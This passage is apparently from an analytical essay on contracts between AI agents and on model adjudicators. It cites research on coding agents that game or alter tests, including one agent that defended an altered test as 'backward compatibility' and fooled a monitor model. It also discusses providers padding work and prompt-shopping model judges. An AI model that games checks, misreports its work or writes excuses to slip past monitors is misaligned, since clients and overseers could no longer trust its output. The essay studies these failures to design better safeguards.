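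Letting agents hand off a task did more to reduce cheating in some models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a repair task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A contract could include the same option. Suppose a provider must deliver 500 rows of prices, but the market offers only 480 one week. The provider must either breach the contract or pad the table. A clause that lets it report the shortage and collect most of the fee removes that reason to pad. The clause doesn't stop a provider that pads because padding is cheaper, and such a provider may also report shortages that don't exist.

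### Checks the provider can't see

A provider can't easily tailor its work to a check it doesn't know. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. But the agents did worse on the unaltered tasks, because the tests contained details of the job that the description left out. Letting the agents read but not edit the tests restored honest performance and stopped tampering, but the agents could still cheat in other ways.

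Hidden checks are fair only if the provider could have met them by reading the contract, as in *SpecBench*. People can usually agree on whether a test goes beyond a specification of how a database should behave, but they may not agree on whether one goes beyond a request for "an accurate picture of the market". The client also has a reason to invent a demanding hidden check after seeing the provider's report. It can rule this out by giving the provider a hash of the checks at signing and revealing the checks after delivery, though the hash doesn't show that they are reasonable.

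Secret checks also become less effective over time, because a provider with a weekly contract gets 52 verdicts a year and can adjust after each rejection. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate on contradictory repair tasks from 33% to 38%. The client can keep changing the checks, but each change requires more drafting.

A related method is to plant a trap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds deliberate loopholes to 89 coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A marketplace could publish a page of absurd prices for an invented supplier and check whether those prices appear in the reports it receives. A provider that copies pages without reading them would probably include them. The trap catches only the shortcut its designer thought of, and it would not catch the screw list.

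### Audits and larger penalties

Inspecting every report properly could cost as much as writing it, so a client might inspect a random few and punish evasion heavily. The earlier condition for deterring breach extends to this case. If the client audits a share r of reports, evasion doesn't pay when

r × D × (q₁ − q₀) > s

where D is now the penalty, q₁ and q₀ are the chances that an audit condemns an evasive report and an honest one, and s is what evasion saves. Listing screws saves $87 compared with an honest search. If the client audits one report in ten, and the audit condemns 90% of evasive reports and 5% of honest ones, the penalty has to exceed about $1,024, or five times the price of the report. An honest provider then loses about $5 a deal on average to mistaken penalties and will charge for it. If the audit catches only half of the evasive reports, the penalty has to be about $1,933,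 and the average cost to an honest provider almost doubles.

Penalties of that size are hard to collect from an agent. An escrow that holds the $200 fee can withhold only $200, and a provider that can return under a new name risks no more than its deposit. The contract must also allow the penalty. A provider that delivered 500 rows has kept its promise as written, so the client can punish it only under a broader clause against abuse.

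The auditor must also check for the right kind of defect. Running the same check again finds nothing, because q₁ and q₀ are then both close to zero and no penalty is large enough. Checking individual rows more carefully works against some evasions. If a tenth of the rows carry stale prices, a random sample of 20 includes at least one 88% of the time. But every row in the screw list is correct and current, so a sample of any size would pass. The defect is in the choice of rows, which the auditor can detect only by considering what the table is for.

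### Why purpose has to come in

A client choosing between pack sizes from one supplier might want exactly those 500 rows, and the same file under the same rule would then be good work. A program given only the file and the rule cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ in why the client ordered the report.

Programs detected the gaming in the coding experiments, but researchers had made the necessary judgments beforehand. They decided which tests contradicted the task, which combinations of features the specification implied, or which shortcut no honest agent would need. A contract drafter who can make similar judgments in advance can enable a program to check for evasion, but only for the kinds the drafter foresees.

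Some cheating can be caught only by reading the work and judging whether it serves its purpose, and models were unreliable at this. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 records of successful cheating and asked them to flag it. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks. In one repair task, the agent was supposed to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names, but a test had been altered to require the outdated name. The agent complied with the test and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4 accepted this explanation. Backward compatibility is often a good reason in software, but here it defeated the purpose of the repair. Both monitors are from 2025. Stronger models may do better, but they will also have to judge excuses written by stronger models.

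## How agents predict what a vague term requires

An adjudicator applying a term such as "reasonable effort" can reject the 500 rows of screws that pass a row count. But for the term to guide the provider's work, the provider has to predict how the adjudicator will read it while still gathering prices.

The provider, the client and the adjudicator may each read "an accurate picture of the market" differently. The provider might take it to mean the ten largest suppliers, and the client might take it to mean every supplier that would deliver to its address, while the adjudicator would accept any group of suppliers that together hold two-thirds of the market. When the provider and the adjudicator differ, the provider either does unnecessary work or loses its fee despite an honest effort. When the client and the adjudicator differ, the client pays for reports it considers too thin or files complaints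 that fail. A provider and client who agree may never need the adjudicator, but if the adjudicator's reading would suit one of them better, that party has a reason to switch to it. A self-interested provider will therefore mostly try to predict the adjudicator's reading, and will care about the client's only as far as it affects complaints and repeat business.

### What uncertainty does to effort

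Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed a firm that must act before it knows where a court will draw the line. They developed the subject further in an article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their variable is the amount of harmful activity, but the model also works for effort. With a fixed penalty for failing, an agent chooses the effort x that minimises

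c·x + K·(1 − F(x))

Here c is the cost of a unit of effort, K is the cost of failing, and F(x) is the chance that the adjudicator requires x or less. Another unit of effort is worthwhile if it raises the chance of passing by more than c/K.

Uncertainty about what a vague term requires affects an agent's effort in two opposite ways. It weakens the reason to make an effort, because careless work may pass. But it also gives the agent a reason to do more than the term probably requires, because extra work still raises the chance of passing. An agent that knew the exact requirement would have no reason to exceed it.

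Suppose each unit of effort costs the provider 1 and failing costs it 20. The provider expects the adjudicator to require about 10 units, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the spread measured as the standard deviation.

| Spread | Best effort | Chance of passing | Expected cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 98% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 83% | 18.2 |
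| 8 | 0 | 11% | 17.9 |

With a spread of 1, the provider adds a safety margin of two units. With a spread of 5, it does almost 50% more than the adjudicator will probably require, and it still fails one time in six. With a spread of 8, even the most useful unit of effort raises the chance of passing by slightly less than five percentage points, which is worth slightly less than the unit costs. The provider therefore does nothing and passes only if the adjudicator is very lenient.

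The provider switches from excess effort to none at a spread of about 6. The 11% in the last row arises partly because the bell curve allows for an adjudicator that requires no work at all. If every adjudicator required at least some work, the provider would still stop making any effort, but at a spread closer to 7.

If one unit of cost is $10, a provider that fails loses its $200 fee for the price report. Its expected profit is $75 with a spread of 1, $18 with a spread of 5, and $21 with a spread of 8. So a provider can expect more profit from sending an empty file under a very vague term than from working hard under a moderately vague one.

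The adjudicator in this example is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell showed that errors can affect conduct even when they don't lean one way, contrary to what some earlier writers had concluded. A larger penalty doesn't reliably correct this effect. With a spread of 8, raising the penalty for failing from 20 to 30 brings the provider back to work, but it then does 17 units.

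Charging only for the shortfall works better here. Suppose the provider pays 2 for each unit it falls short of the adjudicator's requirement, instead of a fixed 20. It then chooses 10 units whatever the spread, because at that point the next unit has a one-half chance of being necessary and so saves 1 on average, equal to its cost. This is what Calfee and Craswell call an incremental damage rule, with the damages scaled up to allow for the chance of escaping them. To apply it, the adjudicator has to state how much effort the term required, which is harder than deciding whether the provider did enough.

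Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, put less weight on changes in effort. They argue that a firm loses more from the higher chance of disapproval, and that this explains why large corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. The example supports them, because a standard with a spread of 5 costs the provider 18.2 on average. The provider would therefore prefer a clear rule that demanded 18 units, even though the adjudicator requires only 10 on average under the standard.

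### The core and the margin

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from its penumbra, where its application is open to debate. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly covers an ordinary car, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a paper on the risks of having language models resolve ambiguity, uses the case of an ambulance. It points out that a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer, but in the penumbra there may be several.

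"Reasonable effort" also has a core of clear cases. A provider that opened no websites fails the standard, and one that checked every supplier twice meets it. The supplier whose website was down on Thursday is a marginal case, and most of the spread comes from cases like it.

Some of the doubt is about what kind of standard "reasonable" is. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) compares several accounts of the reasonable person in negligence law. One defines reasonable conduct as average conduct, and another requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Others rely on social convention or morality. If most providers retry a dead website twice and move on, a provider that does the same meets the average standard, but it fails the cost-benefit test if a $5 phone call would have saved the client an expected $20. Two adjudicators who hold different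 views could therefore each be perfectly consistent and still disagree in cases like this.

Sheppard expects people who automate the test to be tempted to use averageness because it is comparatively easy to program. Two agents can settle the question by adding a few words, such as "the effort that providers on this marketplace usually make".

### What narrows the spread

Those extra words refer to trade usage, which is what people in a trade regularly do. Courts have long used it to interpret contract terms. In 1893 the US Supreme Court treated the rules of the New York Cotton Exchange as part of the contracts made there. But usage may be less settled than courts assume. *Generative Gap Filling* cites research by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, who found that such usages "may not consistently exist, even in relatively close-knit merchant communities". They can also disadvantage newcomers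 who don't know them. In one well-known case, a Swiss buyer and a New York seller went to court over whether "chicken" included old stewing birds. An agent marketplace could avoid some of these problems by publishing figures on what its providers do, such as how often they retry a dead website, though the usual effort isn't always reasonable.

Each past ruling turns one borderline case into a clear one, provided that later adjudicators follow it. Parties who have no rulings to rely on can attach examples to the contract instead. For instance, they could agree that two attempts on the same day are not enough for a supplier with a tenth of the market. This settles the example and, by analogy, cases close to it. The choice of examples matters, as it did when Rhodes's models sorted predicates.

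*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two other methods from law. The researchers were studying constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles, and were concerned that a model can interpret the same principle in different ways. In one conversation, they told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, but later released them, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good.

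One method rewrites a principle to reduce disagreement among a panel of models, much as a government agency clarifies a vague law. The other tells the models which interpretive strategy to follow, much as canons of interpretation guide courts. He and colleagues tested both on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the models agree and highest when they split evenly. Both methods significantly reduced disagreement.

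Agents could do something similar before signing. They could ask several models how "reasonable effort" applies to invented cases, such as a dead website or a stale price, and clarify the phrase wherever the models disagreed. But agreement alone doesn't make a term adequate. Every judge would also agree on what "500 rows" requires, and the provider could meet that requirement by going back to listing screws.

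The parties can also agree on a model to interpret their contract, using the "Choice of Model" clauses that Arbel and Hoffman propose. These clauses specify the model, prompt and tools for resolving disputes about what the contract leaves open. Both sides can run the model before signing to see how it fills the gaps. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a clause that names a model without a version should by default include the model's successors, as references to industry standards often do. Parties can therefore specify the version if they don't want the interpretation to change during the contract. Some courts might not enforce such a clause.

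Even if both sides have seen the model's reading and signed, they may not both accept it. One may have disliked it but kept quiet to save the deal, hoping the issue would never arise. Arbel and Hoffman think courts may need to treat such silence differently from real agreement.

Finally, models may read a phrase similarly because they learned from many of the same documents. *Generative Gap Filling* gives some evidence that much of their accuracy comes from general knowledge of contracts. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, the models chose the right hidden term from four options 68% of the time, compared with 88% when they had the contract's text. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. In a larger set of 119 recent contracts, the models recovered 98% of the hidden terms in promissory notes, which are highly standardised, but only 61% in indemnification provisions, which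 parties tend to negotiate individually.

Similar readings have to be very similar to help much. Suppose the provider's reading and the adjudicator's have a correlation of ρ, and the provider's own reading is that the term requires 10 units. If both readings follow the same bell curve, the spread that remains is

σ·√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the spread for a provider that ignores its own reading. If σ is 8 and the correlation is 0.8, the remaining spread is 4.8. That is enough to stop the provider from giving up, but it will still do nearly 15 units. To bring the spread down to 1, the correlation would have to exceed 0.99.

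### How steadily models read the same words

A model that changes its reading when somebody rephrases the question is hard to predict. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 versions of each of five contract disputes, then compared how strongly models favoured each answer. Choi found that the results depended heavily on the wording, the model, and the method of extracting an answer.

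Arbel and Hoffman recalculated Choi's results to see how often GPT-4.1 would change its verdict. In two disputes it did so for at most 3% of the versions, and in a third for 2% to 9%. In the remaining two, it did so for 28% to 52% and 31% to 47%. Arbel and Hoffman favour using models in contract cases, and the disputes came from their own earlier article, so they are not neutral. But the pattern they describe is what Hart's distinction would suggest, with steady readings in some disputes and unsteady ones in others. The rates also depend heavily on the measure. In one dispute, the model reversed itself at least 28% of the time judging by its token probabilities, but at most 3.5% judging by its stated confidence.

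Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, made simpler changes to the question. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies and asked nine versions of the same question about each. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the order of the options, or asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once.

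That figure overstates how inconsistent the models were, because one differing answer in nine is enough to count as inconsistency. GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Many of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and three of them answered the plain yes-or-no version the same way in every scenario.

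The researchers also compared the models with about 30 people per scenario. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it matched the majority only 83% of the time, even with a cut-off chosen using those answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one scenario, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the house. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

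Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up study by Petersen and others found GPT-5 relatively robust to rephrasing when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still didn't track human judgments well. Other results are more favourable. *Generative Gap Filling* reports that a study by Johannes Kruse accurately reproduced 2,835 people's judgments about ordinary meaning. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* found that models had absorbed patterns of reasoning that ordinary people use in legal judgments. How well a model can stand in for a reasonable person may therefore depend on the question. If the adjudicator is a model, a provider can predict its rulings without knowing what people would think, but clients may be unhappy with the result.

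Models can also agree with each other more than people do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to questions from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading regulation prescribed what to do, everyone agreed. Where it did not cover how to interpret an answer, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed, and only one came close to the third examiner's reading. The study is small, but it illustrates a risk for contracts. An agent that consults several models and finds them unanimous may conclude that a term has a settled meaning when a sensible person would read it differently.

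### Copies of one model

If similar models read terms alike, it may seem best to run both agents and the adjudicator on the same model. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* describes a hypothetical extreme in which a state-run model tells citizens in advance exactly how it would rule on anything they plan to do, which would reduce the spread to zero.

In practice, copies of the same model differ because each has its own instructions and has seen different messages and records by the time it reads the term. Even identical prompts don't guarantee identical answers. *Generative Gap Filling* cites tests in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, despite settings that should have removed the randomness.

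Copies of the same model can also agree on the wrong reading. One of the contracts in *Generative Gap Filling* was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. A hidden clause covered bottles that the manufacturer had made because of the tea company's forecast but that the tea company then refused to take. In 84 runs, models correctly inferred that the tea company had to pay for these bottles, but when asked at what price, all 84 got it wrong. In 81 runs, the model chose the contract price of $8,516, which appeared elsewhere in the document. The real clause let the manufacturer charge either the current market price of $8,950 or its materials and storage costs of $6,400. People did much better on this question. If the two companies and their adjudicator had all relied on one of these models, they would probably have agreed on $8,516 without noticing the error.

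Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the 119 recent contracts, the six models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.54, and all six failed on the same five contracts. Each of the five contained a clause that reversed the usual arrangement, such as one that let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. On two of them, all six models chose the same wrong answer. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models lets the parties repeat and contest a reading, but doesn't give them independent confirmation of it.

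An agent's interests can also lead it to read a term differently from its copies. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party rephrases a question until the model gives the answer the party wants. They cite an experiment by Waldon and others that reversed chatbots' answers to an American judge's questions about the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained" by subtly changing the questions' wording. Copies make this easier because a provider can test its wording on its own copy first, just as it could revise a report until a rating model gave it a 7. The parties can limit this by fixing the prompt in the contract, though the provider still writes the report that the adjudicator reads.

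A provider may also lean towards a convenient reading without trying to mislead anyone, because it is instructed to make money. This can hurt the provider itself. Suppose the adjudicator's requirement averages 10 units with a spread of 1, but the provider expects it to average 8. The provider then does about 10 units instead of 12, and fails 48% of the time instead of 2%. While doing the work, it therefore has good reason to consult a copy of itself that doesn't know which side is asking. Once the client complains, the provider has a reason to argue for the convenient reading, even if the neutral copy has already said that the client is right.

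## How well AI judges apply rules and standards

An adjudicator can be predictable and still decide badly. In two experiments, researchers tested how well language models decide by giving them simulated cases that American federal judges had already decided from nearly the same documents.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The defendant, a high-ranking officer, had supported an army that committed atrocities. The judges had to say whether his conviction could stand without proof that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

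The researchers varied the earlier appeal decision that judges received and the defendant's attitude after the war. Some judges received a decision that made such proof unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others received one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal. Legally, the earlier decision should carry some weight and the defendant's attitude should carry none.

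Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, running each of the four versions 25 times. They compared its rulings with those of 31 judges and 91 law students. Their results imply roughly these shares of decisions upholding the conviction:

| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
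| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |

The human judges' rulings depended on how sympathetic the defendant was and showed no sign of following the precedent. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, the judges upheld the conviction only 40% of the time, while GPT-4o always upheld it. GPT-4o's rulings hardly changed with the defendant. Posner and Saran call this formalism, meaning that a judge decides from the legal materials alone.

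GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than the label "formalist" suggests. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions. The precedent wasn't binding, so these rulings weren't necessarily wrong, but Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, since most real appeals fail. A model that reviews another adjudicator's ruling on a price report could have the same bias.

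The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it still gave sympathy no measurable weight, but it stopped responding to the precedent. Contract drafters who list factors for a model to consider should therefore test whether the list changes how the model treats everything else.

Later models mostly behaved like GPT-4o. In twelve of fourteen reruns, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and ignored the defendant, but both influenced Llama 4 Scout. The cues about the defendant were in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received in full. This casts doubt on Posner and Saran's suggestion that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents.

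### One accident under a rule and a standard

The second experiment compares a rule with a standard directly. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. A passenger had suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

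Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a standard makes the choice depend on which state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. The researchers took that state to be the one where both friends lived at the time. The accident always happened in the other state, so the rule and the standard required the laws of different states.

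*Silicon Formalism*, which is also by Posner and Saran, reports how often the judges and several models gave the expected answer:

| | Under the rule | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 | 22 of 48 |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% |

Overall, the judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time: 10 of the 13 who had the rule did so, compared with 22 of the 48 others. The gap looks large, but few judges had the rule. In a 2019 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but in the published abstract they call the evidence weak at best.

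The rule and the standard also differ in content. A judge who believes that the place of the accident should decide would appear to follow the rule in Wyoming but ignore the standard in South Dakota. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having a standard from the effect of what this standard required.

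### What counts as an error under a standard

Anyone who scores rulings under a standard must decide which answer is right, and others may disagree. *Silicon Formalism* questions whether the South Dakota standard always points to the shared home state. The standard also directs judges to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred and where the parties' relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and called the argument from the shared home in Nebraska "trivial". If the standard allows that reasoning, the judge made no error, and GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the researchers' reading of the standard.

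Many of the judges made identifiable mistakes, however. Of the 26 who gave an unexpected answer under the standard, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved away after the accident, but the standard depends on where people lived when it happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 unexpected rulings.

Bias against the damages cap may explain some of the other errors. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, but the expected answers required it in 46%. Under the rule, the two judges that wrongly declined to apply the cap both invoked a public policy exception. The cap is easier to avoid under the standard because a judge can cite more factors in support.

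South Dakota's standard was also unusually settled. Two earlier decisions in the file had applied the law of the parties' shared home, and Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that this factor had almost become a rule. GPT-5 therefore had much more guidance than an adjudicator applying "reasonable effort" to a price report for the first time. Its result is good evidence that a model can apply a standard narrowed by precedent, but weaker evidence that it can apply one without precedents.

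### Uniform and wrong

GPT-4.1 chose the friends' shared home state regardless of which law it was supposed to apply. Tests in South Dakota alone would have made it look as reliable as GPT-5, but in Wyoming it was wrong every time. A model can therefore give the same verdict consistently and still be wrong. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the error because, as *Silicon Formalism* acknowledges, 200 runs of one model resemble 200 answers from one person.

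GPT-5's uniformity is more convincing because its answer switched when the governing law or the place of the accident changed, and stayed the same when only the sympathetic party changed. A marketplace could test an evaluator for price reports in the same way, using pairs of disputes that differ in one fact. The verdicts should probably differ if the provider missed a supplier with a third of the market in one case and a supplier with 1% in the other, but they should stay the same if only the politeness of the provider's message changed.

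A model that rejected every report with a missing supplier would be consistent, but it would replace "reasonable effort" with a rule that neither party wrote. Providers could learn to evade that rule, such as by adding an outdated price for each supplier they didn't check. Parties who knew about the rigidity before they signed may still accept some of it, because they can adjust the price, but they lose much of the protection against gaming that they chose a standard to get.

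### Posner's case for human judges

Posner remains sceptical that AI will replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, which University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises, he gave three reasons:

- A model can write a plausible legal argument, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced its decision.
- Human judges work within courts that answer to other courts, and they respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce artificially.
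- Models learn from the "official story" of law in published opinions, which differs from how judges actually decide.

Posner's doubt about stated reasons also applies to human judges. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their explanations, although it seems to have influenced them. Three of the 31 wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts, which GPT-4o never did. But a model whose explanation matches its verdict may still have reached the verdict some other way. A losing provider can check whether the explanation fits the contract and the records, but it can't rely on the explanation to predict the next ruling.

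The other two reasons matter more for public courts than for a dispute over $200. Posner sees value in judges departing from the written law because this can prevent unjust results and help the law develop. Two companies whose agents disagree about a price report probably want a judge who applies the contract and ignores which side seems more likeable.

Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and few people would want students as judges. They assume that the professionals' departures from precedent reflected better judgment. Some may have, but the judges upheld convictions more often when the precedent was against conviction, which is hard to explain as good judgment. With only 31 judges, this pattern may be due to chance.

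Posner and Saran allow for AI decisions, subject to human review, in low-stakes disputes that call for applying rules mechanically. That would cover a dispute over a late delivery or a missing row, but not clearly one over "reasonable effort". However, the small sums at stake in most agent deals leave little money to pay a human adjudicator.

### Judging research proposals

In the legal experiments, the file contained statutes and earlier decisions that pointed towards an answer. Model judges have done much worse without such guidance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. No program can check such a choice, and finding out which project would have succeeded could take months.

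The researchers who supplied the labels discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the labels that the researchers held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

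The benchmark is a limited test of adjudicators. It measures agreement with experts' preferences, and the experts could be wrong about which research is better. A commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used few tokens and had no web search. Both the people and Fable might judge better with more time.

Deciding whether a provider made a reasonable effort is probably easier than ranking research ideas, because the adjudicator can compare what the provider did with what other providers do. But some terms require judgments similar to those in TASTE. If a client orders "the most promising strategy for entering the German market", the adjudicator has to compare plans that nobody has tried, and a model's verdict may be little more accurate than chance.

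### Bias and persuasion

Some errors consistently favor one kind of outcome. In a third of its unexpected rulings on the car accident, GPT-4o cited Nebraska's lack of a damages cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. None of the human judges who gave the same unexpected answer mentioned it. *Silicon Formalism* also found signs of cap avoidance in two Llama 4 models, and suggests that the models may have absorbed a common view that caps are unfair. A model could have similar biases about cancellation fees or large companies that withhold payment from small providers.

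Models may even differ on what a contract is. Some legal thinkers treat it as a promise that a party ought to keep, and others as an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model has therefore become "an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company, but the concern is reasonable. One model could judge a client that breaches because paying damages is cheaper more leniently than another model would.

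Each party also writes part of what the adjudicator reads, and can word it to favor its own side. Coan and Surden (2025) had ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus decide the questions in two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and university admissions. The rulings were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the question and to counterarguments. Both models are now old, and constitutional questions leave more room for argument than most contracts.

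The car accident file is a small test of persuasion because it always contained a brief arguing for the wrong state. GPT-5 never adopted that brief's conclusion, but GPT-4o was easier to mislead. In six of its 21 unexpected rulings, GPT-4o mentioned a Hawaiian case that one side had cited, though the case had little bearing on South Dakota law. None of the judges who reached the same result cited the case.

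GPT-5's resistance is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the briefs to resemble ordinary legal argument. A provider could try hundreds of versions on a copy of the model and submit the one that worked best. The researchers didn't test this, so their result is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

There is some evidence that AI judges are more accurate when they hear both sides. According to *Silicon Formalism*, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o could predict court outcomes accurately when it read model-written arguments for both parties. Adding a trained assistant that rated each argument's reliability improved the predictions further. But the models that wrote the arguments had no stake in the outcome, so the result doesn't show how well the method resists deliberate manipulation.

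Procedure can also cause bias, and Wills notes that the order of the evidence can influence even professional judges. A marketplace can easily test a model for this by running each dispute twice, with the submissions in opposite orders. If the verdict changes, it can send the dispute to someone else. This test won't detect a false claim that is persuasive in either position. To detect one, the adjudicator needs records that the parties didn't write, such as signed receipts from suppliers' websites.

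### What a panel adds

A panel of judges can correct individual mistakes if its members don't all make the same ones. Suppose that five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If all five always err together, the panel is right only 80% of the time, and the parties have paid for four redundant opinions.

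Real models fall somewhere in between. In the experiments on hidden contract terms, Arbel and Hoffman measured an average correlation of 0.54 between the errors of different models. One simple way to model this is to suppose that in a share c of disputes all five judges give the same verdict for the same reason, and that in the rest they decide independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then c, and the panel's accuracy is

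0.8c + 0.94(1 − c)

With c at 0.54, the panel is right about 87% of the time, so correlation removes just over half of the gain.

The result is worse if the errors are concentrated in hard disputes. Suppose that three-quarters of disputes are easy, and each judge decides 95% of them correctly. The other quarter are hard because the obvious reading is wrong, and each judge decides only 35% of them correctly. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority of five gets almost every easy dispute right, but its accuracy on hard disputes falls from 35% to 24%. Its overall accuracy is 81%, barely better than a single judge's, even though the correlation between errors is only 0.42. A contract that reverses a usual arrangement could produce such hard disputes.

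Weak judges also limit a panel's accuracy. If five judges each had the 60% accuracy of the best model in TASTE and erred independently, their majority would be right 68% of the time. A panel would need thirteen such judges to match the 77% estimated for a human expert, and there probably aren't thirteen models with independent errors.

Disagreement between models doesn't prove that their errors are usefully independent. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety training of open models, used three small models as judges and took a majority vote. Across about 276,000 items, all three agreed only 22% of the time, and one pair agreed only 36% of the time. If each item has one right answer, two judges that are both right must agree, so that pair can't average more than 68% accuracy. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, which is consistent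 with models agreeing more on terms with fixed answers than on terms that need judgment.

A split can still be a useful warning. In the example with easy and hard disputes, the five judges disagree in 39% of disputes, and more than half of those are hard. If the marketplace accepts unanimous verdicts and sends the rest to a person who is right 77% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 88%, compared with 81% for a majority vote. The panel would still be unanimously wrong in about 3% of disputes, and nobody would review those unless the losing party could request a review.

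## Terms that combine a rule with a standard

An adjudicator that makes mistakes does less harm if it decides fewer questions. Two agents can limit the questions it decides by using a mixed term, which combines a rule with a standard. A program checks the rule in every deal, and the adjudicator applies the standard only when somebody has a reason to ask for a ruling.

In *Problems with Rules* (1995), Sunstein argues that rules give people notice, spare adjudicators from examining every dispute closely and leave less room for favouritism, but produce bad results in situations their drafters didn't foresee. He also describes several forms that fall between rules and open discretion, including presumptions, guidelines, lists of factors and analogies to earlier cases.

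One way out of the dilemma is what Sunstein calls a privately adaptable rule, which settles who is entitled to what but leaves the final outcome to the parties. For the weekly price report, the client could be entitled to 500 rows, while the provider may pay $0.40 for each row it leaves out. In a week when the market offers only 480 prices, the provider pays $8 and hasn't breached the agreement. The rule needs no judge, but it doesn't prevent evasion, since a provider that lists 500 kinds of screw owes nothing. Sunstein also suggests letting officials and citizens soften rigid rules. For two agents, that means giving somebody the power to depart from the rule in a particular deal.

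### A rule with a way out

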